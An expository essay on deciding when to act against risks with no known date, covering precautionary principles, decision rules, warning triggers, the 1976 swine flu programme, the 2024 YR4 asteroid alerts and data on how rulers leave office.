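In the exercise, every sensitivity from 2 to 5 °C is equally likely, so the mean m is 3.5 and the variance V is 0.75. Even if the signal will reveal the sensitivity exactly, V/m² is only about 6%. Acting now is therefore better if delay would raise the cost of the same cuts by more than 6%. If the signal will remove only half of the variance, the threshold is 3%.

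The threshold is this low because the planner already knows that substantial cuts are worthwhile. Even at a sensitivity of 2 °C, the best cut is 57% as large as the one for the average estimate, so the signal can change the size of the cut but can't show that none was needed. The directors, by contrast, had an 80% chance of learning that the plan was useless.

The exercise also overstates the value of waiting. It assumes that a planner who acts now can't revise the cut when the signal arrives, although a real government usually could at some cost. If the planner could revise it, acting now would be better at even smaller delay costs. In most climate decisions, governments can act partly now and adjust later, so a choice between doing everything today and everything next period exaggerates what they would give up by starting.

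### When waiting may mean never

All of these calculations assume that the owner can still buy the precaution later. The philosopher Henry Shue (2015), in *Uncertainty as the Reason for Action*, argues that this assumption may be false for some disasters, and that uncertainty about whether it holds is a reason to act. The last chance to prevent a disaster can come decades or centuries before the disaster. His example is the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet, which most people did not realise could be prevented until it was too late. Research published in 2014 found that the collapse was already irreversible, though it would probably take another two or three hundred years.

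Shue says people should act promptly against dangers that meet three criteria: the possible loss is massive, its likelihood is significant, and prevention doesn't cost too much. They can judge the likelihood significant without a precise probability if they understand how the loss would come about and can see the conditions for it accumulating. If they act and it turns out not to have been the last chance to prevent the loss, they have done more for their descendants than they owed them, whereas if they fail to act at the last chance, the loss is permanent.

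For the younger founder's firm, waiting nine years was 265,000 better than buying now, assuming the plan would still be on sale. If the plan might be available only today, directors who wait risk losing a purchase worth 1.13 million more than its price. They should buy now if the chance that the offer will disappear is above about 19%. They don't have to believe that this is probably their last chance, so Shue is right that uncertainty can justify acting early.

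A last chance to take a precaution removes the advantage of waiting and leaves a choice between now and never, but the precaution may still not be worthwhile. With 2.5 million at stake and a constant 5% hazard, the plan costs 2 million and saves 1.25 million in today's money, so the directors should refuse it even if nobody will ever offer it again. Shue's third condition is meant to exclude bad bargains, but he asks mainly whether people can reasonably bear the cost, and a society can afford many precautions that aren't worth the money.

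A more serious objection is that the costs add up. If twenty dangers each met Shue's conditions and each cost an affordable 1% of national income to prevent, preventing them all would take a fifth of national income. Money spent on one danger can't be spent on another that may also soon be too late to prevent, so a society still has to compare probabilities and savings, even if only roughly.

Shue has a good answer for climate change. He argues that rising carbon dioxide appears to be a necessary condition for many of the possible disasters, including several ice sheets melting and permafrost thawing, so cutting emissions guards against all of them at once. He also cites a 2015 Citigroup report that found the extra cost of a low-carbon path was limited and would eventually turn into savings. Where dangers have no common cause, each needs its own precaution, and the possibility of a last chance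 doesn't determine which precautions to take.

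## What precautionary principles add when the probabilities are unknown

The directors had estimates of the probabilities and the loss, so they could compare buying a succession plan with waiting. Someone deciding whether to allow a new chemical may have no such estimates. For cases like this, governments since the 1980s have increasingly written a precautionary principle into treaties on health and the environment. The rough idea is that it is better to be safe than sorry.

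Carter and Peterson, in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, divide such a principle into a damage condition, a knowledge condition and a remedy. If the possible damage is bad enough and the evidence for it is good enough, people should apply the remedy. The two best-known wordings come from a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992 and from a 1998 meeting of scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists at Wingspread, in Wisconsin:

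| | Rio | Wingspread |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | Threats of serious or irreversible damage | Threats of harm to health or the environment |
| Knowledge | Science need not be fully certain | Science need not have fully established every cause and effect |
| Remedy | Do not use uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures | Take precautionary measures, with the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity |

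The Rio wording rules out the bad argument that we should delay because nobody is certain yet. Sunstein, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, calls weak versions like this a truism, though a useful one. He cites a survey in which nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until we are sure it is a problem. But the Rio wording doesn't settle how much to spend. "Cost-effective" usually means the cheapest way to reach a goal, and a government can find the cheapest way to build a ten-metre dike without knowing whether it needs one. The Wingspread wording is stronger because it covers lesser harms and calls for action. Sunstein notes that how much stronger it is depends on what the proposer has to prove.

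Neither wording fixes how much evidence is enough. Carter and Peterson imagine an experimental reactor that might melt down and kill either ten people or ten billion. Surely weaker evidence would justify precautions in the second case. But if the standard of evidence depends on the severity of the damage, someone has to judge that severity, and developers and environmentalists will disagree. Carter and Peterson think this makes the principle especially hard to formulate. The philosopher Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen, whom they are answering, says politics has to settle such disagreements for any rule that weighs costs, which seems right. The greater difficulty is that a sliding standard makes the principle less distinctive, since it is just Learned Hand's formula if the required probability is the cost of the precaution divided by the harm.

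### Which claim needs the evidence

When an event has no known date, whether a precautionary principle supports acting now depends on whether its knowledge condition applies to the claim that the event will happen eventually or to the claim that it will happen within a given period. The asteroid strike is certain to happen eventually, but its chance in the next twenty years is one in five million. The risk that starts at 1% a year and decays at 2% a year has a 15% chance of occurring over the same period, even though it will probably never occur.

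Suppose a principle calls for precautions against any event that is more likely than not to happen eventually. It would apply to the asteroid but not to the fading risk, even though the fading risk is more than 700,000 times as likely over the next twenty years. Any sensible standard for those twenty years would rank the fading risk above the asteroid.

Requiring only that a threat be plausible doesn't help. The philosopher David Resnik proposes reasonable measures against threats that are plausible and serious. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, he means that there must be scientific arguments for the threat, and people can accept a threat as plausible while thinking it almost impossible. The asteroid easily meets this standard, so Resnik's requirement that measures be proportionate and cost-effective has to exclude the wasteful ones.

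The claim also has to include the harm. The founder's directors can use life tables to estimate how likely a vacancy is, but not how likely the board is to split. The Rio and Wingspread wordings were written for cases where nobody knows whether a substance does harm at all. With an ageing founder or a loaded fault, by contrast, people understand the cause well but don't know when the event will happen.

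The burden of proof raises the same question. Sunstein quotes the president of Friends of the Earth telling a Senate subcommittee in 2002 that dangerous activities should stop "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". Without a time limit, the owner of a dam could never show this, because every dam fails if it stands long enough. But the owner might well be able to show that a failure is very unlikely to drown anyone in the next fifty years.

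### Preparing for the worst

People can decide without probabilities by using the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule is far too cautious for general use. If one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5, maximin selects the first, giving up a possible 8 to protect against losing 1. It is even worse for undated events, because their worst case is always that they happen tomorrow. Under maximin, the directors would pay any price below 50 million for the succession plan, however small the chance of a vacancy or a split.

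The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) therefore defends maximin only under four conditions, which he adapts from John Rawls:

- People cannot know the probabilities, or their estimates are extremely insecure.
- They care relatively little about what they might gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

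The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Gardiner offers insurance as an everyday example of maximin reasoning. People buy insurance to avoid unacceptable losses, but insurers usually have good estimates of the probabilities, so the example supports caution better than it supports maximin.

The computer date problem of 2000 is a better test. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so on 1 January 2000 they might treat the year as 1900. Suppose a hospital was deciding a few years earlier whether to check its equipment. It had no record of similar events from which to estimate the chance of a dangerous failure. A failure during treatment would be unacceptable, and engineers could show that it was realistic by setting a clock forward. Checking would use money that the hospital wanted for other things, but it would pay only once, by a known date, and could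 still run acceptably on the rest. Gardiner's conditions seem to hold at the start. As test results came in, the hospital would learn which machines were at risk and could go back to comparing costs and probabilities.

Frank Church's warning about surveillance doesn't say when a dictator might inherit the NSA's powers. Nobody has a secure estimate of the chance that this will happen, and a tyranny that people cannot resist would be unacceptable. But separate evidence is needed that a dictator could realistically take power within the decision window. The condition about gains is harder still to meet. Under a ban on the interceptions, governments would keep losing intelligence, some of which might have prevented a massive attack, so the cautious option might also have an unacceptable worst case. Requiring a court's permission would sacrifice much less intelligence, so Gardiner's argument supports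 that precaution better than a ban.

The economist Jonathan Aldred interprets the condition about gains differently. On his reading, some outcomes are so bad that no ordinary gain can outweigh them. A ban would then meet the condition no matter how useful the lost intelligence was, unless losing it could also lead to a catastrophe.

Rules that ignore probabilities can also differ on which option is cautious. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson describes a dying lake that iron acetate might save, though it would harm the animals that drink from the lake. He values the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5. Maximin favours doing nothing, because the worst outcome is then −12, compared with −17 if the treatment fails. Minimax regret is the rule of choosing the option that could fall least far short of what another choice would have achieved. Treating the lake in vain is 5 worse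 than doing nothing, and leaving a curable lake untreated is 7 worse than treating it, so minimax regret favours treatment.

### Risks on every side

Sunstein mainly criticizes the strong version of the principle, under which any scientifically plausible risk calls for strict regulation, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He calls it "literally paralyzing" because every option, including inaction, carries some risk. In the swine flu case of 1976, leaving people unvaccinated risked a pandemic and vaccinating them risked side effects, so the strong version would have forbidden both. He thinks people find the principle helpful only because they notice some risks and overlook others. For example, plane crashes come to mind more easily than heat waves.

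This is a good objection to a principle that covers every harm. A principle with a demanding damage condition can distinguish between the options. If it covers only catastrophes, it would have applied to a flu pandemic in 1976 but not to a few hundred cases of nerve disease. Its defenders would still have had to show that the pandemic met the knowledge condition. But sometimes both options could lead to catastrophe, and people then have to compare how likely the catastrophes are. For example, closing nuclear power stations prevents meltdowns but may mean burning more coal and gas, which worsens climate change.

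### Peterson's theorem and the price of avoiding it

Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that a principle that makes such comparisons is incoherent. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out the more powerful of his two theorems. It uses only rankings of likelihood, without numerical probabilities, and shows that four requirements contradict one another:

- **Precaution.** If two acts could lead to equally bad catastrophes, prefer the one less likely to do so, provided that neither chance is negligible and the difference is large enough.
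- **Trade-offs.** A better chance of ordinary benefits can exactly make up for some non-negligible increase in the chance of catastrophe.
- **Dominance.** If one act turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, do not prefer the other.
- **Ordering.** Preferences rank all the acts consistently, so that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

Where Peterson gives up precaution, Boyer-Kassem would give up trade-offs, because he considers a catastrophe so bad that no ordinary benefit compensates for it. This removes the contradiction, but it means that no benefit of any size could justify even a small non-negligible increase in the chance of catastrophe, and few people live or govern by that rule.

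Boyer-Kassem has two other objections. Peterson's theorem assumes that people can list the possible outcomes, but nobody foresaw some of the worst ones, such as the damage that chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer. His precaution requirement also ranks acts only by the probability of each one's most likely catastrophe. In a version of Boyer-Kassem's example with invented numbers, there are two ways to repair a leaking nuclear plant. The first kills the repair team in one set of circumstances, which has a 10% chance. The second kills it in six different sets, each with a 4% chance, for a total of 24%. Peterson's requirement favors the second repair because 4% is less than 10%, even though the total risk is higher.

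Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, answers that circumstances with the same results should count as one, which turns the six 4% chances into a single 24% chance. He concedes that this doesn't work when the catastrophes differ, and limits the requirement to cases where each act has only one possible catastrophe. If a general principle implies something false in those simple cases, it is false.

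### Ignoring small risks

Stefánsson also proves a stronger result. He drops dominance and assumes only that ordinary benefits can sometimes make up for or outweigh an increased chance of catastrophe; they need not balance it exactly. Defenders of precautionary principles who accept this usually let people ignore small risks, and he shows that the two obvious ways of doing so both have problems.

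One version of the principle ignores small differences in the chance of catastrophe, say those below one percentage point. Suppose a policy raises the chance by half a point but brings enough benefits to make it at least as good as the status quo. A second policy adds another half point and more benefits, and a third does the same, so that each policy is at least as good as the one before. But the third policy's chance of catastrophe is 1.5 points higher than the status quo's, so the principle ranks the status quo above it. A defender of the principle has to give up either trade-offs between small risks and benefits or a consistent ranking of the options.

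The other way is to ignore any risk below a fixed threshold, say 1%. Ten chemicals that each have an independent 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe all pass, but together their chance is about 2%, so the set fails even if the chemicals don't interact. Using a threshold therefore means rejecting what Stefánsson calls sub-alternative dominance, the premise that if one option is at least as good as another in every separate part, it is at least as good overall. That premise is easier to give up than a consistent ranking, but a regulator who gives it up can't safely judge chemicals one at a time. She could keep a running total of the risk and refuse applications once it reached 1%, but a chemical's approval would then depend on the order in which applications were considered.

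The same arithmetic applies to years. If a danger with no known date has a 0.2% chance of occurring each year, its risk is below a 1% threshold for any one year but exceeds it over six years. A threshold for negligible risk therefore means little without a stated time period.

### When options cannot be ranked

Many defenders of the precautionary principle say it is meant for cases where people can't compare all the likelihoods, or can't weigh lives, species and money on one scale. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, extends Peterson's results to these cases by asking only which options are acceptable, without assuming that people can rank them.

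Stewart's first theorem concerns a principle with two clauses: if one of two acts is more likely to lead to catastrophe, it is unacceptable, and if both are equally likely to do so, neither is ruled out. This contradicts the requirement that if two acts differ only in that one makes a worse outcome less likely and a better outcome correspondingly more likely, only that act is acceptable. Suppose two policies each carry a 10% chance of catastrophe. One has a 7% chance of killing a thousand people and a 3% chance of killing a million, and the other has those chances reversed. The second clause permits both policies, but the requirement permits only the one less likely to kill a million. A defender should reject the second clause, and Stewart concedes that some would.

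The other theorem shows that Peterson's precaution requirement is inconsistent with the claim that an option is sometimes acceptable even though it is sufficiently more likely than another to cause the catastrophe. This is close to saying that a rule without exceptions can't have an exception, but it does show that incommensurable values don't rescue the principle. A defender has to deny that such cases exist or allow exceptions, and allowing exceptions seems more reasonable.

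Stewart then describes a two-step rule that allows both trade-offs and caution. People start with every set of probabilities they consider permissible. They discard any option that isn't best under at least one set, then choose the remaining option with the best worst-case expected value.

This rule works well for undated events. Suppose the directors know only that the founder's constant rate lies between 0.1% and 10%, and must choose between buying the plan now and never buying it. With 10 million at stake, never buying costs an expected 6.7 million at the highest rate and 0.2 million at the lowest, while buying costs 2 million at any rate. Each choice is best at some rate, and buying has the better worst case, so they should buy. If the range were 0.1% to 1%, never buying would cost less at every rate, so they would discard the option of buying.

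Paul Bartha and his co-authors reverse the order, avoiding catastrophe first and maximising expected value second. This is closer in spirit to the strong principle, but it no longer protects against taking a precaution that no permissible estimate supports.

### A cap that binds later choices

Martimort and Guillouet (2020), in *Precaution, Information and Time-Inconsistency*, give a different reason for precaution. They treat the precautionary principle as a cap on a risky activity. Nobody can adjust the cap for a fixed period, as with the four-year ban on genetically modified crops that Switzerland voted for in 2017.

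In their model, an activity at level x yields ζx − x²/2 at each moment, where ζ is a constant. Someone who ignored the future would choose x = ζ, where the yield is highest. A catastrophe arrives at a low constant rate until the total of past activity passes a tipping point, and at a higher rate after that. If the rates are 1% and 5% a year, the average wait is 100 years before the tipping point and 20 years after it. Catastrophe is certain in the long run either way, so caution can only delay it.

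If the decision-maker knows where the tipping point is, a cap is useless. He already keeps the activity below ζ and reduces it as the tipping point approaches. Once he has passed it, further restraint can't lower the rate, so he returns the activity to ζ. A cap is also useless if he doesn't know where the tipping point is but finds out as soon as he passes it.

A cap can help when he never learns whether he has passed the tipping point. He would like to commit himself to low activity in later years, which would improve his chance of surviving to enjoy them. But when those years come, he has reason to choose more activity than he planned. A cap restrains him, though it also prevents him from adjusting to how much activity has accumulated. Martimort and Guillouet prove that the benefit of the cap outweighs this drawback when he is unlikely to pass the tipping point early. This is because he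 is most tempted to do too much too soon when the danger seems distant.

Although they call this deep uncertainty, their decision-maker knows the tipping point's probability distribution. The cap solves a self-control problem that could arise even when probabilities are well known. In later work, *Acting in the Darkness*, Guillouet and Martimort (2026) also narrow the case for the cap, adding that surviving past activity suggests the tipping point is farther away. If decision-makers can observe past actions, they can work out how their beliefs should have changed and follow the best path, so a cap has little to correct. If they can't, Guillouet and Martimort find that the resulting mistakes have only minor effects on welfare.

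The case for a cap is stronger when officials have biased beliefs. *Institutional Design for Environmental Acts* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) shows that limiting early activity can then improve welfare, because a constitution can't specify what officials should do in every situation. But a cap also binds officials whose beliefs are sound, and it can outlast the reasons for it. Austria, for example, banned nuclear power in 1978, arguably before greenhouse gases had become a strong public concern.

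## Deciding now to act when a warning sign appears

A cap restrains people from the day it starts, whether or not the danger is near, while a trigger requires little of them until the sign appears. For instance, the founder's directors could put off buying the succession plan but agree now to buy it once she has been off work through illness for four weeks. If they merely waited, without such an agreement, they would have to argue about both the sign and the response while she was in hospital.

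A trigger protects the firm only if several things are in place before the sign appears:

- The sign is something people can measure. "Four weeks off work" will do, but "serious concern about her health" invites an argument.
- Somebody watches for the sign and reports it to the people who decide.
- The plan is ready to carry out, and the money for it is available.
- Someone has the authority to act. In this firm the founder holds all authority, and she may not agree that she is too ill to work.
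- The warning time is longer than the lead time.

### How probable is probable enough

A four-week illness doesn't prove that the founder is about to leave, so the directors need to know how probable her departure must be before they respond. Suppose that a precaution costs C, works only once, and prevents a loss of L if the event comes. Acting costs C whatever happens. Doing nothing costs pL on average, where p is the probability of the event given the sign. Acting is therefore cheaper when

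p > C / L.

Forecasters call this the cost-loss rule. It is Learned Hand's formula with both sides divided by the loss, L, which again includes only the loss that the precaution can avoid.

Suppose the firm can hire a stand-in manager for the length of one illness for 2 million, and that this would save an expected 10 million if the founder left during the illness. The directors should hire the stand-in if the chance that the founder leaves during the illness is above 20%. This threshold is far higher than the 1.25% a year at which the timing rule favours buying the lasting plan, because the stand-in's fee covers only the time until the founder recovers, while the lasting plan continues to protect the firm.

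At a bar of 20%, the firm should accept up to four false alarms for each additional vacancy that a stricter rule catches. Suppose that, across many such firms, a rule of four weeks' absence would catch six vacancies and set off three false alarms, while a rule of one week would catch seven and set off thirteen. The one-week rule adds ten false alarms, at a cost of 20 million, and the one extra vacancy it catches saves only 8 million after paying for the stand-in. The four-week rule is therefore better, even though the one-week rule averages fewer than two false alarms per vacancy.

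### A trigger against buying now

The directors can compare a trigger for the lasting plan with buying the plan today. Take the case with K = 2 million, D = 10 million, and both the hazard h and the discount rate r at a constant 5%. The factor h/(r + h), which converts a saving at her departure into today's money, is then a half, and buying now is worth

D·h/(r + h) − K = 10 × 0.5 − 2 = 3 million.

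Now suppose that a warning comes in time with probability q, that there are no false alarms, and that the firm buys the plan only when it gets a warning. If the warning comes shortly before she leaves, so that the interest in between is negligible, the trigger is worth

q(D − K)·h/(r + h) = q × 8 × 0.5 = 4q million.

Buying now is better if 3 is more than 4q, which means unless q exceeds 75%. For other figures, the two choices are equally good when

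q = 1 − b/h,

where b is the bar from the timing rule, rK/(D − K), or 1.25% here. A founder with a 2% hazard needs a warning that works only 37.5% of the time to make the trigger better, and one with a 10% hazard needs 87.5%. Watching for the sign also costs money. A yearly medical examination at 20,000 would cost 200,000 in today's money over the expected wait, and it would raise the required q from 75% to 80%.

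A trigger can be worth having even when the precaution isn't worth buying today. With 2.5 million at stake, buying now loses 750,000, but the trigger is worth 250,000 times q.

False alarms change less than one might expect when the plan lasts. After a false alarm the firm owns a plan that is worth buying anyway, so it has simply bought it later than it could have. If false alarms come at a rate of f a year, the trigger is worth

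(0.4q + 3f) / (0.1 + f) million,

which is above 3 million exactly when q is above 75%, as before. However, if each false alarm uses up a 2 million stand-in, the required q rises to 0.75 + 5f. One false alarm a century makes it 80%. With one every twenty years, even a perfect warning does no better than buying the lasting plan now. False alarms also matter when the plan is a bad bargain. With 2.5 million at stake, a trigger that catches every vacancy still loses money if it gives a false alarm more often than once in thirty years.

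### Swine flu without a checkpoint

In 1976 the American government started a vaccination programme in response to a single warning sign, an outbreak of swine flu at a military base. On 2 April officials told the states to start vaccinating people as soon as field trials, tests and bottling allowed, hoping to reach most of the country before the next flu season. Vaccinations began on 1 October in the states that had vaccine. By then no epidemic had appeared anywhere, even during the southern hemisphere's winter.

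More than 40 million people had received the vaccine by mid-December, when the government suspended the programme because of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome. The usual estimate is about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or some 400 cases. Joseph Califano, the new health secretary, had been in office for less than two weeks when he had to decide whether to release vaccine that his department was still withholding. He then asked Harvey Fineberg and the political scientist Richard Neustadt to examine what had happened.

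Neustadt and Fineberg, in *The Swine Flu Affair*, concluded that officials had committed themselves too early to more than was necessary, and that making the vaccine and giving it should have been separate decisions with checkpoints between them. Wecht, a harsher critic, thought the programme scientifically unjustified from the start and also faulted the government for not seriously re-evaluating it as problems arose.

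The cost-loss rule by itself could have justified the injections even if a pandemic was quite unlikely. Suppose, for illustration, that a pandemic would seriously harm 50 in every 100,000 healthy adults, that the vaccine would prevent all of this harm, and that a case of Guillain-Barré counts as equal harm. If the only choice is between injecting in October and never injecting, then injecting is better when the chance of a pandemic is above one in 50, or 2%. But the government could also have stored the vaccine and waited. If a campaign started when the virus reappeared could still reach 80% of people in time, the expected harm in a pandemic would be about 11 in 100,000 instead of 50. Injecting everyone beforehand would then be better only if the chance of a pandemic were above about 9%.

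It is doubtful that a late campaign could have reached 80%. The actual campaign took eleven weeks to reach a fifth of the population, a pace at which reaching everyone would have taken about a year. An epidemic would have brought people forward faster, since in August only 53% of Americans intended to get the injection. Even so, a stockpiling plan would have needed a much faster way of vaccinating people, and it would have had to be built that summer.

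Another swine flu appeared in 2009. American officials prepared for full-scale vaccine production while leaving several later decisions open, according to Pink Sheet's *Vaccine For Swine Flu Faces Multiple Decision Points By Government* (2009). *The Challenge of Providing the Public with Actionable Information during a Pandemic* (Gerwin, 2012) reports that officials paid careful attention to Neustadt and Fineberg's lessons, but that the public's beliefs about the vaccine still didn't match what the government was telling them. This time the virus did spread, and most of the vaccine arrived after the autumn wave had peaked. Separating the decisions kept the government's options open but didn't speed up vaccine production.

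### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers fixed their triggers for asteroids years before they needed one. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) collects observations and issues warnings. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), whose members are mostly space agencies, works out how a mission might respond. SMPAG wanted criteria that were short enough for a layman to follow and that rested on sound technical analysis. The two bodies proposed these in IAWN and SMPAG's *Status report by the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN)* (2017):

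- IAWN warns of any object over 10 metres across with more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth.
- SMPAG starts planning mission options if an object over 50 metres across has more than a 1% chance of hitting within fifty years.
- Preparations on the ground begin if an object over 20 metres across has more than a 10% chance of hitting within twenty years.

The 1% threshold for warnings is a compromise between alarming people too often and warning them too late. If the estimates are accurate, about 99 of every 100 objects with exactly a 1% chance of impact will miss. That is acceptable because a warning does very little harm compared with an impact. The threshold for planning a mission is lower than the one for preparing on the ground, which makes sense because a mission has a longer lead time and planning one costs far less than flying it. At a 1% chance of impact, *Planetary Defense Conference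 Exercise 2017*, a rehearsal, recommended getting better observations and assessing the options, but not starting real preparations for a mission.

A telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. Its possible impact date was 22 December 2032, and a month after the discovery its estimated chance of hitting the Earth passed 1%. IAWN waited until three centres that calculate orbits agreed on this, according to SMPAG's *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025). Then it issued its first ever formal notification, IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), which put the asteroid's width at 40 to 90 metres and warned of blast damage as far as 50 kilometres from the impact. The probability then changed quickly:

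| Date in 2025 | Chance of hitting the Earth | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 1.3% | IAWN notifies the United Nations and SMPAG |
| 31 January | 1.3% | SMPAG meets and decides that it is too early for immediate action |
| 5 February | 1.6% | SMPAG calls specific mission recommendations premature and plans to review this by early May |
| 18 February | 3.1% | No new formal step, since the next bar is 10% |
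| 19 February | 1.5% | Observations continue |
| 20 February | 0.28% | IAWN checks that the estimate stays below 1% |
| 24 February | 0.004% | IAWN gives the all-clear |

The figures from 18 February onwards come from NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) and IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025). The European Space Agency's estimate peaked slightly lower, at 2.8%.

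ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) explains that this rise and fall is normal. At first astronomers know only that the asteroid will be somewhere in a long band of possible positions, and the chance of an impact is roughly the share of the band that the Earth covers. New observations shorten the band. Halving it roughly doubles the probability if the Earth is still inside, but the probability drops almost to zero once the Earth falls outside. A run of increases is therefore no reason to expect another. If the estimates are accurate, a tenth of the asteroids that reach 10% go on to hit, so an asteroid at 1.3% has at most a 13% chance of ever reaching 10%.

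IAWN (2025) also recorded, after its meeting on 4 February, that it had decided in advance when to send another notification. It would do so if the probability rose above 10%, fell below 1%, or was still above 1% when the asteroid faded from view around April. The swine flu programme had no comparable rule for calling off the injections or for what to do if no news came.

### What a harder case would have required

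The asteroid was an easy test of the system because the possible impact was nearly eight years away and astronomers could expect much better information within weeks at little cost. If the chance had still been several per cent in April 2025, they would have had to wait until June 2028 for the next observations from the ground. *Preliminary Analysis into the Feasibility of Missions to Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2025) found that a launch near the end of 2028 would be favourable, but waiting for those observations would have left only about six months to build and test a spacecraft. Deen and Lam (2026) thought in *2024 YR4* that observations in 2028 would come too late to prepare a mission to redirect the asteroid. Governments would probably have had to start building a spacecraft based on the 2025 estimate. IAWN's rule covered what to report at the end of April but didn't commit anyone to building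 one.

A similar problem arose when the asteroid no longer threatened the Earth but still had about a 4% chance of hitting the Moon, which could have endangered satellites and people working there. That was four times the threshold for a warning about the Earth, but there was no threshold for the Moon. According to IAWN's *Summary* (2026), the network's committee concluded in February 2026 that lunar impacts don't require formal alerts, though it might notify people at a higher level if human life were at risk.

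The James Webb Space Telescope settled the question that same month by detecting the asteroid when it was far too faint for any telescope on the ground. In *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026) predicted that it will pass about 22,900 kilometres from the centre of the Moon. Ground-based astronomers would have needed two more years to get the answer. If the Moon had been in danger, the extra warning time from better monitoring might have decided whether a mission was possible.

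The same researchers expect new surveys to find many more small asteroids that become too faint to see before anyone can determine their orbits. In 2025 IAWN estimated that an asteroid of this size would reach a 1% chance of impact about once in fifty years. Better surveys will probably make warnings more frequent, even though no more asteroids will be heading for Earth. The cost-loss rule still gives the same threshold for acting on each warning, unless people stop paying attention after several all-clears. Each false alarm would then do additional harm, which would be a reason to raise the threshold.

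### Vague signs and late signs

SMPAG's size condition turned out to be ambiguous. It required an asteroid to be over 50 metres across but didn't specify whether the best estimate or the whole estimated range had to exceed 50, and the estimate for 2024 YR4 was 40 to 90 metres. The group's web page, *Space Mission Planning Advisory Group*, records that SMPAG considered the facts and started to discuss activities but went no further. Farnocchia (2026), in *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4*, later put the diameter at about 61 metres, so the asteroid had met the condition all along. The ambiguity did no harm this time, but in a case with less warning, an argument over the meaning of "greater than 50 metres" could have used up months of the lead time.

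A sign can also be clear but appear in cases where harm is unlikely. Suppose again that half of all vacancies at the founder's firm are planned retirements, which rarely lead to a split. A trigger based on announced retirements gives warning of half the vacancies. But with a 2% chance of a split after a retirement, the plan saves an expected 1 million and costs 2 million, so the directors shouldn't buy it even when the sign appears. The trigger is therefore worthless, while buying the plan now is still worth 3 million. A trigger's value depends on how much of the avoidable harm comes with a warning. At Parkfield, people who relied on a foreshock would have had seventeen minutes' warning in 1934 and 1966, and none in 2004.

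When warnings come but are often too short, preparation can help by reducing the lead time. Suppose the founder's illness gives an average of one year's warning, with a constant hazard after the sign appears, and the firm pays only for a plan finished in time. If the plan takes six months to put in place, q is e^(−0.5), or 61%, and buying now is better. If having lawyers draft the papers in advance cuts the lead time to three months, q rises to 78%. The trigger is then worth about 115,000 more than buying now, less the lawyers' bill. Drafting the papers also means the directors won't be working out the details for the first time in an emergency.

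### Commitments that people drop when they bind

When the sign appears, people have to pay for the precaution, and they find reasons not to. The directors who set the trigger may have left the board. The founder, back at her desk after five weeks, may take the purchase as an insult. The risk that people won't act weakens a trigger in the same way as an unreliable sign. If a warning has a 90% chance of coming in time, but there is a one in five chance that the directors then fail to buy, the chance of protection is only 72%. That is below 75%, so they should buy the plan now. People who doubt that they will keep a commitment therefore have a reason to act early, even when the sign is reliable.

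IAWN sent its notification on time, but sending one takes little money or effort, so its conduct in 2025 is weak evidence of whether governments would pay for a deflection mission if the risk reached an agreed threshold. Nobody had promised that they would. AI developers' if-then commitments are harder to keep, because a developer that promises safeguards if a model shows a stated capability has to pay for them when it does.

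The firm can make its trigger harder to abandon by setting the money aside in advance, or by giving the decision to an outsider who doesn't pay for the precaution. Setting the money aside gives up some of the advantage of waiting, because the firm can't use it for anything else. The outsider may be too willing to spend the firm's money.

The directors can also have honest reasons to change a trigger. If the price of the plan doubled, or doctors learned that most four-week illnesses are harmless, they would be right to choose a different one. They could allow changes at any time but have them take effect only a year later, so that nobody can rewrite the trigger during the illness that set it off. The drawback is that a trigger they know to be bad stays in force for another year.

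## Leadership succession

Every ruler leaves office eventually, just as the founder will leave her firm. The founder's 5% yearly chance of leaving was invented, but political scientists have recorded how thousands of real rulers left office, and life tables give the chance of death at each age. Records of what happened next also show how often a ruler's death leads to the upheaval that people fear.

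### How rulers leave

Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, in *Introducing Archigos*, describe a data set with 3,025 entries for the people who effectively ruled 188 countries between 1875 and 2004. The mean time in office is 1,523 days, or 4.2 years, so the entries add up to roughly 12,600 years of rule. Dividing the number of exits of each kind by that total gives an average hazard rate:

| How the ruler left | Entries | Rate per year |
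|---|---|---|
| Under the country's own rules, such as an election or term limit | 1,955 | 15.5% |
| Irregularly, such as a coup, revolt or assassination | 577 | 4.6% |
| Natural death | 184 | 1.5% |
| Removal by another state | 72 | 0.6% |
| Retirement through ill health | 60 | 0.5% |

Rulers vary widely around these averages. The median time in office is two years, but one ruler in twenty lasts more than sixteen. If every ruler had the same constant rate of leaving office and the mean were still 4.2 years, the median would be 2.9 years and only about one in fifty would last more than sixteen. So a ruler who gets through the early years is less likely than average to leave in the following year, either because he has made himself secure or because the insecure rulers have already gone.

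How leaders leave office also varies with the political system. *Political Loyalty and Leader Health* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2018) classifies countries by the size of the winning coalition, the group of supporters a leader needs to stay in power. Where the coalition is smallest, 46% of leaders left irregularly and 13% died in office. Where it is largest, as in established democracies, fewer than 1% left irregularly and 3% died in office.

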